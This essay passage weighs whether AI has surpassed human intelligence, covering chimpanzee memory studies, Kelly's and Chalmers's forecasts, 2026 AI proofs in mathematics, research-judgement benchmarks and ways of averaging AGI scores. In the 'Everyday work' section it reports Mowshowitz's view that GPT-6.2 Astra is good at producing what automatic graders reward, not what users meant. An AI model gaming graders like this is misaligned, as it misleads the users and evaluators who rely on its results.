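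His example is based on a 2007 experiment in which the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed numerals on a touch screen and then covered them with white squares. Participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the numerals stayed visible for about two-thirds of a second. When the numerals stayed for only 210 milliseconds, the students' success rate fell to about 40 per cent, while Ayumu's remained close to 80.

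But Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the five-numeral version, and both matched him (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*). In 2010 Cook and Wilson reported that two trained students substantially outperformed him. Matsuzawa had meanwhile reported that chimpanzees succeeded 80 per cent of the time with eight numerals, so the five-numeral results did not settle the dispute. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, reviews the criticism and concludes that the claim of superior memory does not hold up.

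People also do better in wider comparisons. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, like a child of four or five, while adult humans can hold about seven. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports better results from a task in which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already chosen. The best of them remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Even *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees*, a 2009 review that accepts chimpanzees' superior performance with numerals, finds them worse than humans at several other tasks, including imitation.

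Russell's chimpanzee example is therefore doubtful, but his argument still works with other animals. Squirrels, which Kelly uses as an example, remember where they buried thousands of acorns, yet people are clearly better than squirrels at achieving most kinds of goals.

People came to control the fate of other species through abilities that help with many goals, such as language, planning, cooperation and toolmaking. To gain similar control over us, a machine would need advantages of similar breadth, perhaps in science, strategy and persuasion. The comparison does not show that superiority at any few abilities is enough, and calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic without displacing us. Power over people is also different from intelligence, since a virus could kill us without being intelligent. Russell's argument works best for a machine that gains power by pursuing many different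 goals more successfully than we do.

### A Cambrian explosion or a nuclear one?

Kelly does not expect such a machine. On The Technium, he predicts "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the period more than 500 million years ago when many new kinds of animal appeared. He expects "extra-human" minds that differ greatly from one another, each strange and useful in its own way.

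Many observations would fit both forecasts. Kelly and Chalmers both expect machines to outperform people at more tasks, so one more superhuman skill would not tell us who was right. Kelly also argues that only the resources going into AI are growing exponentially, not its intelligence, but whether a gain counts as exponential can depend on the scale. Other observations would be more informative:

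| What to observe | Chalmers's forecast | Kelly's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that design their successors | Each generation improves on the last by about as much as before | Improvements soon shrink, or mainly produce new specialists |
| Abilities that are hard to score, such as political judgement | Many rise as design ability rises | Most stay where they are |
| The best system at each task | One system, or one family of systems, leads at more and more tasks | Different systems lead, and gains in one ability cost something in another |
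| Tasks at which people beat every single machine | The list becomes short and unimportant | The list stays long and includes things we care about |

To make the first comparison fair, researchers would have to separate improvements the machines make from those due to more human effort or more computers. Several generations of steady gains would support Chalmers but would not prove that the gains will continue, because, as Ord notes, returns over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode. A few early failures would not prove Kelly right either, since Chalmers's argument requires only one type of system to work.

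Kelly's forecast allows for the kind of mind that Chalmers's argument requires, one that can create a greater mind that can create a greater one in turn. Kelly lists it among the many kinds of mind he thinks possible, along with one that can imagine a greater mind but cannot make it and one that can make a greater mind "but no more".

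## Have AI systems surpassed human general intelligence yet?

By late 2026, AI systems were better than people at many tasks, including some of the hardest in mathematics, but no system was better at everything. It is harder to say whether any system had greater overall ability than people, because that depends on how much its weaknesses count.

### Six months of mathematics

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. No language model had resolved even a somewhat famous problem before, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations mathematicians use to study moving fluids can break down. It was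 one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven had been solved before.

In October, OpenAI released more than 700 results at once, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop". They included solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof had been written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

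The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

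No mathematician has ever made progress on hundreds of research problems at once, so AI is clearly superhuman in the speed and range of its mathematics. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence that AI can find proofs no person could, partly because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it in late November. If it is correct, a person reached the same result at about the same time.

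AI was also much worse at explaining the Riemann proof than at finding it. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have not yet learned why from this proof. Human experts have, however, unpacked AI's proof, a month earlier, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim about the same function, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

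### Research beyond mathematics

A computer can check a proof, but most research has no such test. OpenAI tracks how its coding agents do on the company's own AI research in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents' success varies greatly with the task, as these estimates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) show:

| Research task | Completed without human help |
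|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (23% in March) |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (13% in March) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

The agents' success rate rose a lot between March and October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, the rate would have risen even without better agents. The figures also do not directly compare agents with people, who fail at some of their tasks too.

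Choosing what to work on is a different skill from doing the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research written by a Claude model. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so about 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing.

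Some of this gap may arise because, when two proposals answered the same research question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. On 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues therefore think future models could catch up. However, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

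TASTE cannot show that a machine has better judgement than people, because it treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. A machine with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on research published up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the right topics and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human work, above all on their chance of success, and the AI ideas that resembled no human paper did worst. These results count against the possibility that the models' ideas were different but just as good. The comparison favours the human ideas, though, because they had already worked well enough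 to be published.

Models may be better at making decisions within a project than at choosing between projects. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that come up in the middle of long research and engineering tasks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. This is a better result than Fable 5's nearly identical score on TASTE, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders. Guessing each time between two options would score only 25 per cent.

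### Everyday work

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is one organisation's view of its own work, and many people would not meet its standard either. But the result shows that a model can lead an overall ranking and still fall short of a competent specialist.

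The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes one way this can happen. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant, so it would look better on tests than at work. His evidence is mostly his own and other users' experience, which is less reliable than a controlled test.

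Models are also uneven in perception and movement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to perform tasks that require manual dexterity, both of which most people do without effort. The mathematical results are not evidence about these abilities, because proving a theorem doesn't require sight or dexterity.

On the single-scale view, these combinations are surprising. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If intelligence were one quantity, a system that could help prove the hypothesis ought to find ordinary office work easy. Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. We might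 then have models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Hong's results fit this possibility better. They are also compatible with the strong general factor found in language models, because that factor comes from comparing models with one another, not with people.

### Adding up the scores

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the best-known attempt at an overall score in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They score a system from 0 to 100 per cent on ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten. GPT-4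 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58 per cent.

Progress varied widely between the abilities that make up the average. GPT-4 scored 0 per cent in both vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored 40 in vision and 60 in hearing. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in speed or in retrieving long-term memories, and it scored 0 for storing long-term memories.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. For example, a machine that scores 100 in mathematics, 100 in writing and 10 in memory would average 70, higher than a person who scores 60 in each, despite its much weaker memory.

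| Method | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by 3 | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the cube root | 46 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean: divide 3 by the sum of 1/score | 25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

The machine is ahead on the first method and behind on the others, although its abilities are the same throughout. All four methods belong to one family, the generalised means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

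M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more a weak ability pulls the result down. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. In the example, this gives the machine about 47 and leaves the person at 60. By the same method, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

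This measure depends heavily on how it treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the result would be about 4 per cent. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent instead of 0 for storing memories, a difference too small to notice in a memory test, the result would more than double to about 40 per cent.

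Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30 per cent for storing memories but otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, at 61 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Whether the score should rise that much depends on how tasks use the abilities. Someone who cannot form lasting memories will struggle in almost any job that builds on last week's work, even if they are good at mathematics. They could still solve a puzzle that takes an hour, and the arithmetic mean would describe that kind of work better.

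Fourati supports the stricter measure by pointing out that its result for GPT-5 is close to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles that require finding the rule behind a few examples. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-4's result of 7 per cent is also close to its score of about 6 on a set of difficult language puzzles. This support is weak because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-5 might have scored 58 per cent on easier puzzles, which would have seemed to confirm the plain average. The puzzle scores are also from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what models can do a year later.

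Neither measure was designed to show that a machine has surpassed us. Both treat 100 per cent as the level of AGI and allow no ability to score higher, so a machine would get no extra credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that scored 100 per cent on all ten abilities would at least match a well-educated adult on each, and would dominate that adult if it were better at any. It might still be worse at abilities the list leaves out, such as manual dexterity.

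Another approach is to describe the unevenness itself. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, call models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The researchers propose profiles and metrics to record this jaggedness. A pluralist will find such a profile more informative than a single score. A hospital or a software company could use it to judge whether a model's weak spots matter for its own work, though no one could use it to determine whether the model is smarter than a person.

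### Is human-level AI already here?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level AI has already arrived. The weak spots described above do not refute this claim by themselves. People have weak spots too, and we don't say that someone who can no longer form new memories has lost all general intelligence. By the same standard, a system that can converse, program and do research mathematics may well count as generally intelligent.

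Hendrycks's definition supports the opposite verdict, at least for GPT-5, which scored well below 100 per cent. It requires a system to match an educated adult across a fixed list of abilities, and lacking any one of them counts as a failure. OpenAI defines AGI differently, as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Its own agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so there is little reason to think they have met that standard. People can therefore agree on what today's models can do and still disagree about whether those models are at human level.

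The answer also depends on which humans we mean. TASTE and Epoch AI compared models with specialists. Most people have never read an AI safety proposal and might do no better than a model at judging one. Today's models probably surpass the average adult in most areas of written knowledge, but fall short of good specialists in many of them. A system that beat the average adult overall would meet Chalmers's standard for "AI". It would still have to beat the most intelligent human to reach his "AI+", and the *Nature* argument does not include the claim that any system has done so.

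### How the predictions have done

Many predictions about what machines would never do, or would do only much later, have failed.

| Prediction | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Descartes: no machine will find the right words for the endless situations of ordinary conversation | Language models converse on almost any subject |
| Penrose: a computer-controlled robot will not converse fluently about mathematics | Models do this routinely |
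| The mathematician Terence Tao: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | It came in November 2026 |
| Expert forecasters: a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem will fall by the end of 2026 | One did |
| Kelly: no one machine will do everything we do better than us | True so far |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel: people will probably keep some advantages | True so far |

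The forecasters were not necessarily wrong, since events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. Descartes and Penrose made a more serious mistake. Like Landgrebe and Smith, they expected conversation to expose machines, but machines now converse well. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that systems built in the next few decades would be "decoys" that fail under rigorous testing. Some systems have failed demanding tests, including Epoch's. But the Riemann proof passed a check of 17 million lines, which is about as rigorous as a test can be.

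Kelly's prediction has held up so far, but it has no deadline, so only a machine that beats us at everything could refute it. Chalmers would also expect machines to have uneven abilities before they surpass us. Kelly's broader picture, in which progress mainly produces many different specialists, has held up less well. Claude, for example, is a general-purpose model that writes software, answers everyday questions, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, if Mowshowitz is right that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at hard problems but has become worse at understanding what users want, some gains may come with losses elsewhere.

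Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected people to keep some advantages even over machines that are extremely good at the kinds of work professors take pride in. Events since February 2026 fit this prediction well, but it would also come true if people kept only trivial advantages, such as knowing where they left their keys. It matters more whether they keep important ones, such as judging which research is worth doing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which suggests that some human advantages may not last long. The TASTE results give a reason to doubt this, because some models that did very well on general tests were still close to guessing when they judged research. However, 92 pairs of proposals are too few to compare models precisely.
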